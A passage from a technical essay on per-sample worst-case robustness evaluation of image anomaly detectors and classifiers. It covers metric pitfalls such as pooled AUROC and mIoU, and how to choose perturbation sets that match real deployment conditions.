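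Stangl and colleagues maximised the loss separately for each image, using up to 200 steps of Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size to each parameter. They started from the unaltered image and from four random settings. The restarts were crucial because gradient search easily gets stuck when optimising rotations.

The loss guided the steps, but for an image with a defect, the method kept the version with the lowest AUROC within that image. For an image without a defect, where AUROC is undefined, it kept the version with the highest loss.

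The loss is a usable guide for the search but a poor measure of how much harm a change does, because small changes in loss can accompany large changes in AUROC. On MVTec, the average loss rose only from 0.075 to 0.085 while pixel AUROC fell by 20 points. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and when scores are close together, small shifts are enough to reorder them. Two of the image models that Stangl and colleagues tested had the same average loss on unaltered MVTec images, 0.108, but pixel AUROCs of 59.1% and 37.7%.

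### One change for all images

Stangl and colleagues first applied the same rotation, hue shift or saturation shift to every test image. On MVTec, small rotations changed pixel AUROC by up to 3 points for most objects, and the gap between an object's best and worst angles was up to 10 points, as with capsules. AUROC rose and fell irregularly as the angle changed, so the result at 20 degrees is a poor predictor of the result at 25.

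Hue shifts had a smoother but larger effect, with differences of up to 15 points for objects such as pills and metal nuts. The screw photographs are grey, so changing their hue did nothing. On VisA, the differences reached about 40 points for some objects, including one type of circuit board under rotation and one type of macaroni under hue shifts.

Each figure is the gap between the scores at the best and worst settings, not the drop from the score on unaltered images, which may lie anywhere between the two. Each figure also covers only one type of change, while the per-sample scores below combine all three. Only part of the difference between the two sets of results therefore comes from choosing a separate change for each image.

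### A separate change for each image

The next table gives scores on unaltered images and after the joint search over all three changes. The backbone is the CLIP model inside WinCLIP. Jeong and colleagues normally used ViT-B/16+. ViT-L/14 is a larger model, and FARE² is a version of ViT-L/14 with extra training to withstand worst-case pixel noise.

| Dataset | Backbone | Pixel AUROC | AUPRO | F1-max |
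|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec | ViT-B/16+ | 80.1 → 59.8 | 64.2 → 23.6 | 24.1 → 12.8 |
| MVTec | ViT-L/14 | 59.1 → 26.4 | 21.9 → 4.25 | 9.9 → 7.68 |
| MVTec | FARE² | 37.7 → 24.2 | 10.6 → 3.54 | 8.3 → 7.80 |
| VisA | ViT-B/16+ | 76.4 → 40.3 | 55.4 → 16.0 | 10.9 → 2.28 |
| VisA | ViT-L/14 | 59.3 → 19.9 | 26.3 → 3.59 | 2.89 → 1.37 |
| VisA | FARE² | 30.6 → 16.5 | 4.81 → 2.12 | 2.10 → 1.37 |

In their abstract, Stangl and colleagues report drops of "up to 20%" in AUROC and 40% in AUPRO. Both figures are percentage points and match the results for ViT-B/16+ on MVTec. The AUROC figure is too low for VisA, where the same backbone lost 36.1 points and ViT-L/14 lost 39.4. In their conclusion, they give the largest AUROC drop as 40%, which agrees with the table.

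AUPRO fell further than AUROC for ViT-B/16+ on both datasets. On MVTec it lost 63% of its original value, so the map covered much less of the average defect at the same rate of false alarms. The drop in AUPRO is probably the more important result for a factory that has to find small scratches.

An AUROC below 50% means that defect-free pixels tend to score higher than defect pixels. Pure guessing can also score below 50% in a worst-case search, because the search keeps only the lowest score among the versions of an image. If a detector's maps are unrelated to the defects, and its AUROC on each version is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%, the lowest of ten versions averages about 42%. The 40.3% score therefore doesn't prove that ViT-B/16+ has learned the wrong rule.

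On unaltered images, Stangl and colleagues measured pixel AUROCs for WinCLIP of 80.1% on MVTec and 76.4% on VisA, lower than the 85.1% and 79.6% that Jeong and colleagues reported. Stangl and colleagues tested fewer objects and chose WinCLIP partly because the anomalib library has an open-source implementation of it. Either the smaller set of objects or the different implementation could explain the gap.

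Of hue, saturation and rotation, changing hue alone lowered scores the most on VisA on average, while on MVTec the order depended on the backbone. Combinations of only hue and saturation generally lowered scores more than combinations that included rotation, which Stangl and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of searching over angles. If colour changes alone also lowered a metric that averages over images more than all three changes together, the search must have been incomplete, because the joint set contains every colour change at zero rotation. With a pooled metric, such a reversal can happen even when the search is complete.

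### Was the adversarially trained backbone more robust?

FARE² lost only 13.5 points of pixel AUROC on MVTec and 14.1 on VisA, less than either of the other backbones. Stangl and colleagues interpret this as a sharp trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, but I think even that interpretation is too favorable to FARE².

Its pixel AUROC on unaltered MVTec images was 37.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing every score in its maps, so that high scores marked sound areas, would have given 62.3%. Such a low starting score limits how far it can fall. As a share of its starting value, it lost 36% on MVTec, compared with 25% for ViT-B/16+. For a lower bound, the final score matters rather than the size of the drop, and its AUROC and AUPRO after the search were also the lowest of the three on both datasets.

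F1-max shows the floor most clearly. Flagging every pixel finds every defect, so if a share $p$ of pixels is defective, F1-max can never be below

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

With 0.69% of pixels defective, flagging every pixel gives the floor score of 1.37%. ViT-L/14 and FARE² both scored exactly 1.37% on VisA after the search, which suggests that neither did any better than that. A drop from 2.10% to 1.37% is small, but it is the largest possible from that starting score.

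It is unclear why FARE² ranks the pixels backwards. Its extra training may have caused a mismatch between its image and text vectors. Jeong and colleagues got a pixel AUROC of 22.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, with a variant of WinCLIP that scored CLIP's internal vectors for small patches instead of encoding each window. They suspect this happened because CLIP never learned to match those vectors with text. The published results don't test whether a mismatch also explains FARE²'s scores.

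### Why a pooled metric breaks the guarantee

A search can minimise accuracy one image at a time, but not pixel AUROC. With $D$ defect pixels and $S$ sound pixels from all the images of one product, and ties counting as half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{DS}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}[z_d > z_s].$$

The AUROC over all photographs compares every defect pixel with every sound pixel, including those in other photographs. If 100 photographs all have the same number of defect pixels and the same number of sound pixels, only 1% of the pairs lie within one photograph. Choosing a version of a photograph by its own AUROC considers only that 1%.

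Two tiny images are enough to show the problem. Image 1 has one defect pixel and one normal pixel, and the evaluator permits two versions of it, a and b. Image 2 has two defect pixels that each score 0.6 and one normal pixel that scores 0.5, and these scores stay the same under both a and b.

| Change | Defect in image 1 | Sound pixel in image 1 | AUROC within image 1 | Loss on image 1 | Pooled AUROC |
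|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.667 |
| b | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.833 |

Within image 1, change b is clearly worse because it ranks the sound pixel above the defect. Both the loss and the image's own AUROC would select it. The pool has six pairs of a defect and a sound pixel. Under b, only the pair in image 1 is in the wrong order, so pooled AUROC is 5/6. Under a, image 1 is in the right order, but its sound pixel scores 0.80 and outranks both defects in image 2. Two pairs are therefore wrong, and pooled AUROC is 4/6.

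An evaluator who picks the worst version of each image would report a worst case of 0.833, although a permitted change lowers the score to 0.667. If a is the unaltered photograph, the "worst-case" score is higher than the ordinary one. The earlier order of the scores can also reverse, because applying a to both images gives a uniform score of 0.667, below the per-sample score. The uniform score avoids this problem because the evaluator can compute the pooled metric for each setting and take the lowest.

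Stangl and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of versions is not optimal for the pooled metric, and call minimising that metric "generally intractable". WinCLIP does score 59.8% under the set of changes they chose, but another permitted set may therefore give a lower score. Choosing by loss also misses the worse option in the example, but on real images it should work better than choosing by each image's own AUROC, because lowering the scores of defects and raising those of sound areas also affects pairs across images.

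An evaluator willing to accept a low bound can guarantee one by recording each defect pixel's lowest score over all permitted changes and each sound pixel's highest, then computing AUROC from those scores. Any pair that a permitted plan puts in the wrong order is also in the wrong order under these extreme scores. In the example, image 1 gets 0.55 for its defect and 0.80 for its sound pixel, and pooled AUROC is 3/6, or 0.5. This is below the true minimum of 0.667 because the defect's score comes from b and the sound pixel's score comes from a.

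Averaging the AUROCs of separate images would restore the usual argument, at least for images with a defect, but it would hide a real problem that pooling scores across images reveals. If a bad lamp raises every score in one photograph by 0.3, the order of scores within that photograph stays the same, but a factory that uses one threshold for all its photographs gets many false alarms.

### The same problem in segmentation

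Research on semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns each pixel to a class such as road or person, has dealt with this problem more directly. Its usual metric is mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels the model correctly assigned to the class by the number that either the model or the label assigned to it. With 80 correct pixels, 20 false and 20 missed, the result is 80/120, or 66.7%. The standard version sums the pixel counts over all test images before dividing and then averages over the classes, so changing one image affects the denominator for all of them.

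Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, used two workarounds. The first gives the search an easier target. Leaving the false pixels out of the denominator can only raise the result, so for class $c$, with $TP_c$, $FP_c$ and $FN_c$ for correct, false and missed pixels,

$$\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c+FN_c} \le \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c}.$$

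The right side is the share of the class's pixels that the model gets right. Its average over classes is a sum with one term per image, in which pixels of rare classes have more weight. A search can therefore lower the average one image at a time, and mIoU can't be higher than the resulting average.

The second workaround is a way to choose among several attacks for each image. Croce and colleagues start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the whole test set. They then go through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU, and repeat until no switch lowers it further, typically after 5 to 10 rounds. This takes almost no computation once the pixel counts for each image and attack are available. On one of their models, the best single attack lowered mIoU from 75.9% to 38.4%, and the combined attacks lowered it to 34.6%.

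The same switching would work for pooled AUROC. In the two-image example, an evaluator who starts from b would try a, see the score fall from 0.833 to 0.667, and keep a. With many images, the method can still stop before reaching the worst combination if no single switch lowers the score, so its result remains an upper bound on the true minimum.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) also calculates mIoU for each image and averages the results. For this version, picking the worst of the paper's ten attacks on each image does give the lowest score those attacks can produce. The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions, as these results on PASCAL VOC show. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

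| Model | Pooled mIoU | Mean of per-image mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, trained only on attacked images (SegPGD) | 23.27 → 5.88 | 36.10 → 13.31 |
| Croce and colleagues' smaller model | 72.09 → 32.79 | 74.07 → 13.20 |

Under attack, the second model does more than five times as well on the pooled metric but no better on the per-image one. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that its robustness on large objects comes at the expense of small ones, since attacks deleted small birds from its output but left a large bird mostly intact. The pooled metric gives large objects more weight because they supply most of the pixels. Pixel AUROC is biased towards large defects in the same way, which is a good reason to report AUPRO alongside it.

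### Tests of newer detectors

WinCLIP is now an old baseline. Newer methods such as *AF-CLIP* adapt CLIP by training it on public industrial datasets, then test it on products from other datasets. *AF-CLIP* (2025) reports a pixel AUROC on MVTec 1.2 points above that of AnomalyCLIP, another such method. Rotating all the photographs by the same small angle changed WinCLIP's score by up to 3 points, so a slightly tilted camera might erase a lead of this size.

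A model can also have a high pixel AUROC and still flag many defect-free pixels. *AdaptCLIP* (2025) lists a pixel AUROC of 98.1% for carrots in a related MVTec dataset, but only 24.5% for the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when many of the flagged pixels are defect-free. Zero-shot detection is still unreliable on unaltered images of some products. The model in *Deciding Without Pointing* (2026), which judges whole images, scored 0.517 on MVTec's pills, close to chance, and its comparison with WinCLIP was inconclusive.

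Nobody seems to have repeated the per-sample search over rotations and colours on these newer methods. Most recent tests use changes fixed in advance or drawn at random. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec with random textures, which lowered the scores of popular detectors by 1.7 to 16 points and sometimes changed their ranking. Each photograph got one random background, so these are average-case results, and a search for the worst background would probably find larger drops. The results also show how much Stangl and colleagues left out by using only plain backgrounds.

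*RobustMAD* (2026) tests small language models that answer inspection questions about photographs. It applies motion blur to a random half of the images and low light to the other half, so no image has both. This too is an average-case design. *Domain Adaptation of Attention Heads for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) examines a newer CLIP-based detector under distribution shift, noise and occlusion, but only through example images, which can't give a failure rate.

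Most of this research concerns physical damage such as scratches. According to *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), researchers have paid less attention to logical defects, such as a missing part or the wrong number of screws. *VID-AD* (2026) tests these under several capture conditions and reports a separate score for each, so the lowest is a uniform worst-case score over those conditions. It concludes that a detector is less sensitive to backgrounds and poor image quality when it compares written descriptions of the images instead of their visual features. This advantage shrinks when descriptions of the same defect vary between conditions.

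*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) is the recent work closest to the per-sample search. It tests detectors that have seen a few defect-free examples against worst-case pixel noise. With eight hazelnut examples, the noise lowered whole-image AUROC from 99.75% to 54.00% and the per-region overlap score from 96.57% to 73.30%, but pixel AUROC only from 99.52% to 93.93%. An evaluator who reported only pixel AUROC would have missed that the detector could barely tell cracked hazelnuts from sound ones.

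## Do the permitted perturbations match real conditions?

A per-sample worst-case score is a lower bound on performance in deployment only if the perturbation set contains the changes that images undergo in deployment. The test set can't confirm this, because it contains no images from the new conditions. Evaluators have to choose the perturbations using other evidence, and every kind of evidence they have used so far is incomplete.

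### Too narrow or too wide

Suppose the cameras in a factory tilt by up to 12 degrees. A model's true worst-case score is 88% for tilts of up to 5 degrees, 80% for tilts of up to 12 and 45% for tilts of up to 90. Its accuracy in use is 83%. The 5-degree range omits tilts that occur in the factory, so its score of 88% is not a lower bound. The 90-degree range gives a valid bound, but 45% is so low that the factory might reject a usable model.

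Adding perturbations to the permitted set can lower the true worst-case score but never raise it. An evaluator can therefore produce a wide range of scores for the same model by changing the limits on perturbations, so a low score doesn't show that the test was realistic. Conditions that never occur loosen the bound but don't invalidate it. Images whose labels no longer hold are a more serious problem because they can push the score in either direction, as the inverted 6 did.

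Besides covering each parameter's range, the permitted perturbations also need to include every category of change that occurs in use. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, point out that natural shifts usually change many things at once, such as background, resolution and viewpoint. They sorted 40 synthetic changes into six categories, including blurs, spatial changes, lighting changes and colour distortions, according to whether training on one change protected a model against another. They then measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost under each change. The losses had an average correlation of 0.67 for two changes from the same category and 0.10 for two from different categories. A good score under rotations is therefore almost no evidence of robustness to colour distortions.

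### Setting the limits

The obvious way to check that altered images still match their labels is to show them to people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Participants saw each photograph for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on an icon, giving 11,400 answers in all. An evaluator could use data like these to cap the distortion at the strongest level at which people still nearly always choose the correct class.

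Such a limit can be too strict. On three of the six distortions, the best model did far better than the best person, so a model can still recognise some objects after people no longer can. Li and colleagues also trained one large model further on photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on pictures rebuilt from small tiles of other pictures, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures partly covered by image patches. The distorted pictures still contained evidence for the right answer, although the model probably found it in cues that people don't use. A recognition test also doesn't show whether a condition ever occurs. For example, most people can recognise an upside-down mug, but that is irrelevant if every mug on the line stands upright.

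Perceptual distance is a cheaper criterion. It compares the features that a neural network computes for two images instead of comparing their pixels, and the evaluator permits every altered image within some distance of the original. The trouble is that the distance has no physical unit and doesn't have to follow the label. A hairline crack turns a sound part into a defective one while barely changing the picture, whereas a brighter lamp can change the whole picture and leave the part sound. (Some work on proofs has a model learn the perturbation set from pairs of images instead.)

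An engineer can also measure the operating conditions themselves, for example by logging the camera's tilt and the brightness of the lamps for some weeks, and permit everything between the lowest and highest readings. If the readings are independent and come from stable conditions, it is easy to work out how much this range is likely to miss. Each of $n+1$ readings is equally likely to be the highest, and equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that the next reading falls outside the range of the first $n$ is

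$$\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

With 599 readings each of tilt, brightness and focus, the chance that a new reading falls outside the logged range is 0.33% for each quantity and at most 1% for the three together. If $q$, the share of images with changes outside the set, is 1%, a true worst-case score of 60% supports a bound of about 59%. The weak point is that this assumes conditions stay stable. A log that covers only the summer has no readings from a cold, foggy January morning, or of anything the engineer didn't think to measure.

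Test designers often settle for plausible values instead of measured ones. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) imitates drift in defect inspection with blur, noise, shadows, changes in camera position, and factors of 0.5 to 1.5 for brightness, contrast and saturation. It applies one or two randomly chosen changes to each test image. Brightness, contrast and saturation all have the same range, which suggests that it was chosen by convention rather than measured.

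Another option is to take photographs of each object under many real conditions and let the search choose among them. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) provides 120 pictures of each specimen from different angles and under different lights, and deliberately keeps the sensor noise, glare and underexposed areas. The label stays correct because the object is the same in every picture. The set is still limited to the angles and lamps used in the laboratory.

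### Generated images with a second model as judge

Fixed ranges also limit the evaluator to changes that are easy to describe with a few numbers. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator to produce a wider variety of changes, mostly of style, and other models to check the labels.

1. The generator alters the image slightly, in a direction that raises the loss of the model under test.
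2. A group of pretrained models, CLIP among them, votes on what the altered image shows.
3. If the majority gives the original label, the altered image becomes the new starting point, and the process repeats up to a limit of 50 rounds.
4. At the first rejection, the process stops and keeps the last version that passed the vote. If even the first alteration fails, it keeps the original image.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.26% on unaltered photographs to 30.59% on the generated ones. ConvNeXt, a newer network, fell from 82.05% to 45.44%. Swin was slightly less accurate than ConvNeXt on unaltered photographs but fell only to 54.93%.

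Zhang, Liu and colleagues use a vote because any single judge, including CLIP, makes mistakes that would put wrong labels into the test. But a majority can also be wrong. If the judges accept a picture that has turned into something else, the model is marked wrong for a correct answer and its score is too low. If they reject a picture that people would still recognise, the search stops early and the score is too high. Such rejections are especially likely on the images that matter most, because the judges may well misclassify the same pictures as the model under test. The test will therefore tend to hide any weakness that all the models share.

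The accuracy figures cover only the images for which the generator produced an acceptable alteration, so they are not per-sample worst-case scores for the whole test set. The procedure also does not check whether the generated styles resemble any inputs the model will receive in use.

### The worst frame of a real video

*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, by Shankar, Dave and colleagues, avoids the question of realism by using only changes that a camera has recorded. They picked a random frame, the anchor frame, from each video in two existing collections, ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB. They then took up to ten frames before it and ten after it, all within about 0.3 seconds.

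Neighbouring frames can still differ a lot when the camera or the object moves fast, so four trained reviewers compared each neighbour with its anchor. They saw one pair at a time, because people easily miss large changes in a whole sequence. They rejected a pair if either label was wrong, if the motion, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one of the frames. The four then reviewed the rejected and uncertain pairs together and counted a pair as similar only if a strict majority agreed. Of 71,660 pairs, 57,897 passed, covering 3,139 anchor frames. The reviewers also added missing labels to 834 of the 2,030 anchors they kept from Youtube-BB.

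Shankar and colleagues call their metric pm-k, for "plus or minus k frames". If $\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)$ is the set of approved frames within $k$ frames of anchor $a_i$, then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{pm-}k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{b \in \mathcal{N}_k(a_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(b) = y_i].$$

This is the per-sample worst-case score with video frames as the perturbation set. Each anchor has only about 20 frames, so the evaluator can run the model on all of them and find the true worst case for this set.

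The table gives accuracy on the anchor frames and on the worst frames for $k = 10$.

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 67.5% → 52.5% | 57.0% → 43.8% |
| ResNet-50 also trained on JPEG-compressed images | 68.8% → 53.2% | 62.3% → 45.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 trained against worst-case pixel changes | 54.3% → 40.8% | 53.6% → 43.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained further on video frames | 80.8% → 65.7% | 91.4% → 82.0% |
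| ResNet-152 trained further on video frames | 84.8% → 70.2% | 92.9% → 84.7% |

Further training on video made ResNet-50 13 points more accurate on ImageNet-Vid-Robust but left its 15-point drop unchanged. Training on compressed images didn't reduce the drop either, which is evidence against the idea that compression artefacts in the videos cause the failures. Three object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, lost 12.5 to 15.7 points of mean average precision, partly because they drew boxes in the wrong place.

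According to the abstract, the median drop over all the classifiers was 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. The appendix lists every model, and the medians of those lists are about 17 and 15. The second figure in the abstract therefore seems too low. (The paper also gives 14.4 points in places for ResNet-152's drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, although its accuracies differ by 14.6.)

Human review made the drops smaller. For the ResNet-152, the drop went from 16.2 to 14.6 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 10.0 to 8.2 on YTBB-Robust, so bad pairs explain only a modest part of it. Review had a much larger effect on the worst-case score, which is the lower bound. That score rose from 64.1% to 70.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 78.1% to 84.7% on YTBB-Robust, because review removed mislabelled and blurry anchors as well as dissimilar neighbours.

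Performance dropped less when every model was tested on the same set of bad frames, but the drop was still substantial, so some frames are evidently hard for most models.

The metric also explains a disagreement with an earlier study. Gu and colleagues found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. They measured how often a correct answer stayed correct at one exact distance from the anchor, so a model that failed on a different frame in each video could still do well. Under pm-k, a model fails a video if it misclassifies any frame in the neighbourhood.

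These scores are lower bounds on accuracy when a system reads one approved frame from each of these clips, whichever frame it gets. The ordinary ResNet-50 will then be right on at least 52.5% of the clips in ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But a third of a second is too short to capture a sunset, a change of season or a lens getting dirty. The review narrowed the set further by removing frames with strong motion or blur, even though a camera on a moving car will record plenty of them and the label is often still correct. Checking that images look similar makes the results easier to interpret, but it can exclude conditions a system has to handle.

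### Do synthetic scores predict accuracy on new photographs?

Most evaluators still use synthetic changes, because collecting and labelling new photographs is expensive. In the largest early check on this practice, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including synthetic corruptions, worst-case pixel changes and several sets of new, unedited photographs. One of the photograph sets was ImageNetV2, which three of the same researchers had helped collect by repeating the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test set.

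More accurate models generally do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues first removed this effect. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big).$$

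If a model scores 76% on the new photographs and the curve predicts 74%, its effective robustness is 2 points. For ordinary models on ImageNetV2, the curve fitted almost perfectly, so clean accuracy alone was nearly enough to predict their accuracy on the new photographs.

Synthetic tests added little to that prediction. Among the other models, which had extra training data or some protection against shifts, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to worst-case pixel changes. Some individual tests were more closely related to performance under real shifts, with brightness and Gaussian blur tracking accuracy on new photographs and worst-case pixel changes tracking the pm-10 results on video. Models trained against pixel attacks exceeded the predicted pm-10 accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust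 and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But their initial accuracy was lower, and among the ResNet-50s, their worst-frame accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points lower on YTBB-Robust than without such training.

Low correlations like these mean that synthetic scores are a poor basis for choosing a model, but they don't test the lower bound. Suppose three models have worst-case scores of 30%, 40% and 50%, and real-shift accuracies of 75%, 70% and 75%. The correlation is zero, yet every score is a valid lower bound. If the scores were 60%, 70% and 80% and the accuracies were 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation would be perfect, yet every bound would fail. ImageNetV2 also consists of different scenes, and a bound over changes to existing images doesn't cover a new mix of scenes.

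The choice of synthetic changes affects how well they predict performance on natural images. Laugros and colleagues generated 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs and compared them with five sets of natural images. Benchmarks with six corruptions from only two of the six categories had an average correlation of 0.695 with ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. The average was 0.757 with one corruption from each category and 0.796 with three from each. These correlations are much higher than 0.24, but the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Laugros and colleagues used fewer models and measured the plain drop in accuracy instead of the part that clean accuracy fails to predict. In their results, more varied benchmarks did better on all five sets, which supports building a perturbation set from several kinds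 of change instead of making one kind very fine-grained.

### Are the standard corruptions still unfamiliar?

Many tests of this kind assume that the perturbations were absent from the model's training data. That was roughly true for models trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clean. But models such as CLIP were trained on hundreds of millions of web images, and Li and colleagues argue that most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to these models.

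*LAION-C* gives three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web images. Searching LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions quickly turned up similar pictures. The 58 models tested had largely levelled off on ImageNet-C, with an average accuracy near or above 60%. By a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, LAION is about 40 from ImageNet-C but about 70 from the paper's replacement benchmark, also called LAION-C. The replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as bent vertical line segments and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. It also separates models better. Among nine models trained on LAION images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks.

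This makes the older results harder to interpret. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied data was the only measure that helped against several natural shifts, and some of that benefit may have come from similar images in the training data. Such overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the best models in the *LAION-C* tests matched or beat the best human participants on distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data.

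A perturbation can still be used for a lower bound if the model saw it in training. If lenses blur in use and the model handles blur well because it trained on blurred pictures, the evaluator still needs its score under blur. The score is misleading only when someone treats it as evidence about a change that is missing from both the training data and the perturbation set.

*LAION-C* would make a poor perturbation set for a bound. One of its distortions rebuilds each picture from tiles of other pictures, which no factory camera does. Li and colleagues also set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or the vision model ViT-B would do no better than guessing. A worst-case search over all the levels would therefore often pick images at or beyond the limit of recognition, and the score would mostly reflect how the designers set that limit.

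### Defect detection under changed lighting

Manufacturers can often say which conditions change, and lighting is usually one of them. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor to the MVTec photographs that Stangl and colleagues used. The best detectors scored within a percentage point of each other on the older set. The new one has more than 8,000 photographs of eight kinds of product, including transparent and overlapping objects with extremely small defects, and no method reached an average AUPRO of 60% when it was released.

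The test photographs in the dataset from the company MVTec show products under several kinds of lighting, some of which may be missing from the training images. According to MVTec, one hidden test set shows the same scenes as another but under varied instead of regular lighting, so most of the difference between a detector's scores on the two sets should come from the light. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the detector MSFlow scored 51.1% lower on an AUPRO metric under varied lighting, presumably as a share of its score under regular lighting. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025) lists robustness to real shifts among the problems that research on defect detection has not yet sufficiently addressed.

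*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) breaks down the results on the public test images by type of lighting. INP-Former compares each part of a photograph with a few prototypes of normal appearance. The table shows how much the results change from regular lighting, in percentage points, for versions with one and six prototypes. Shifts 2 and 3 cover seven of the eight kinds of product, and shift 4 covers only one.

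| Lighting | AUPRO, one prototype | Whole-image AUROC, one prototype | AUPRO, six prototypes | Whole-image AUROC, six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposed | −3.05 | −2.61 | −4.70 | −4.04 |
| Overexposed | −0.28 | +0.73 | +0.49 | +1.11 |
| Shift 1 | −4.28 | −5.07 | −9.26 | −1.72 |
| Shift 2 | +0.46 | −0.24 | −3.40 | −0.15 |
| Shift 3 | −1.43 | −6.72 | −5.90 | −2.53 |
| Shift 4 | −8.88 | +6.67 | −13.15 | +12.00 |

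Underexposure does more harm here than overexposure, which you wouldn't expect from a symmetrical range of brightness factors. The worst lighting also depends on the model and the metric. Excluding shift 4, the worst condition for whole-image AUROC is shift 3 for the first version and underexposure for the second, while for AUPRO it is shift 1 for both. In shift 4, the detector got better at telling defective items from sound ones but worse at marking where the defects were. The figures come from one training run per version, so differences of about a point may be chance. A label like "shift 1" can also refer to different lighting changes on different products.

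Because each figure is for a single condition, these results can give a uniform worst-case score but not a per-sample one.

### Testing the set against real photographs

None of these studies tests whether a model's accuracy after a real shift stays above its per-sample worst-case score over synthetic changes. Taori and colleagues come closest, with worst-case scores and real shifts for the same models, but they correlate the two rather than testing the bound. A direct test needs photographs of the same items under ordinary and changed conditions. The public part of MVTec AD 2 has these, because it shows the same scenes under different lighting.

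The evaluator would run the worst-case search on the photographs taken under regular lighting and record which items pass every permitted change. Then the evaluator would run the model on the real photographs of the same items under other lights, with a fixed threshold so that each item gets a clear right or wrong. Let $v$ be the share of all items that pass the search but fail in the real photograph. An item that passes the search and isn't one of these must be right in the real photograph, so

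$$A_{\text{real}} \ge A_{\text{found}} - v.$$

Comparing only the two totals can be misleading. Suppose 600 of 1,000 items pass the search, for a score of 60%. In the real photographs, the model gets 90 of those 600 wrong, but it gets 110 of the other 400 right because they weren't photographed under their worst conditions. Its actual accuracy is 62%, so the lower bound holds, but only by luck, and $v$ is 9%.

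Each of those 90 items is worth investigating, because the search may have missed a harmful setting within the permitted range, or the real lighting may have had an effect that the set doesn't contain, such as glare across a curved surface. A finer search on the same items can help distinguish these cases. If the set is too narrow, the evaluator can widen it, but should then measure $v$ again on new photographs, because a set adjusted to fit the old ones will look better on them than it really is.

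## Which distribution shifts fall outside the bound?

The per-sample worst-case score is a lower bound on accuracy in deployment only if the scenes there are like those in the test set, apart from permitted changes in how they look. The search alters each test image but keeps its label and its weight in the average. It can't change how often each kind of scene occurs, add an object that no test image shows, or change what a label means. Any of these shifts can push accuracy below the score, even if the search was exhaustive.

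### A different mix of scenes

Consider a test set for a car's camera with 90% day scenes and 10% night scenes.

| | Day | Night | Test set, 10% night | In use, 50% night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| Per-sample worst-case score | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |

Judged by the test-set total alone, the lower bound is 85%, but the model's accuracy falls below that even without perturbation once more than 22% of the scenes are at night. If half the car's scenes are at night during a northern winter, its unperturbed accuracy is 72.5% overall.

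This is a subpopulation shift. *ProME* (2026) defines it for data that mix several groups: the proportions $\pi_g$ of the groups may change, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. If the model's accuracy on group $g$ is $a_g$ and the new proportions are $\pi'_g$, accuracy changes by

$$\sum_g (\pi'_g - \pi_g)\, a_g.$$

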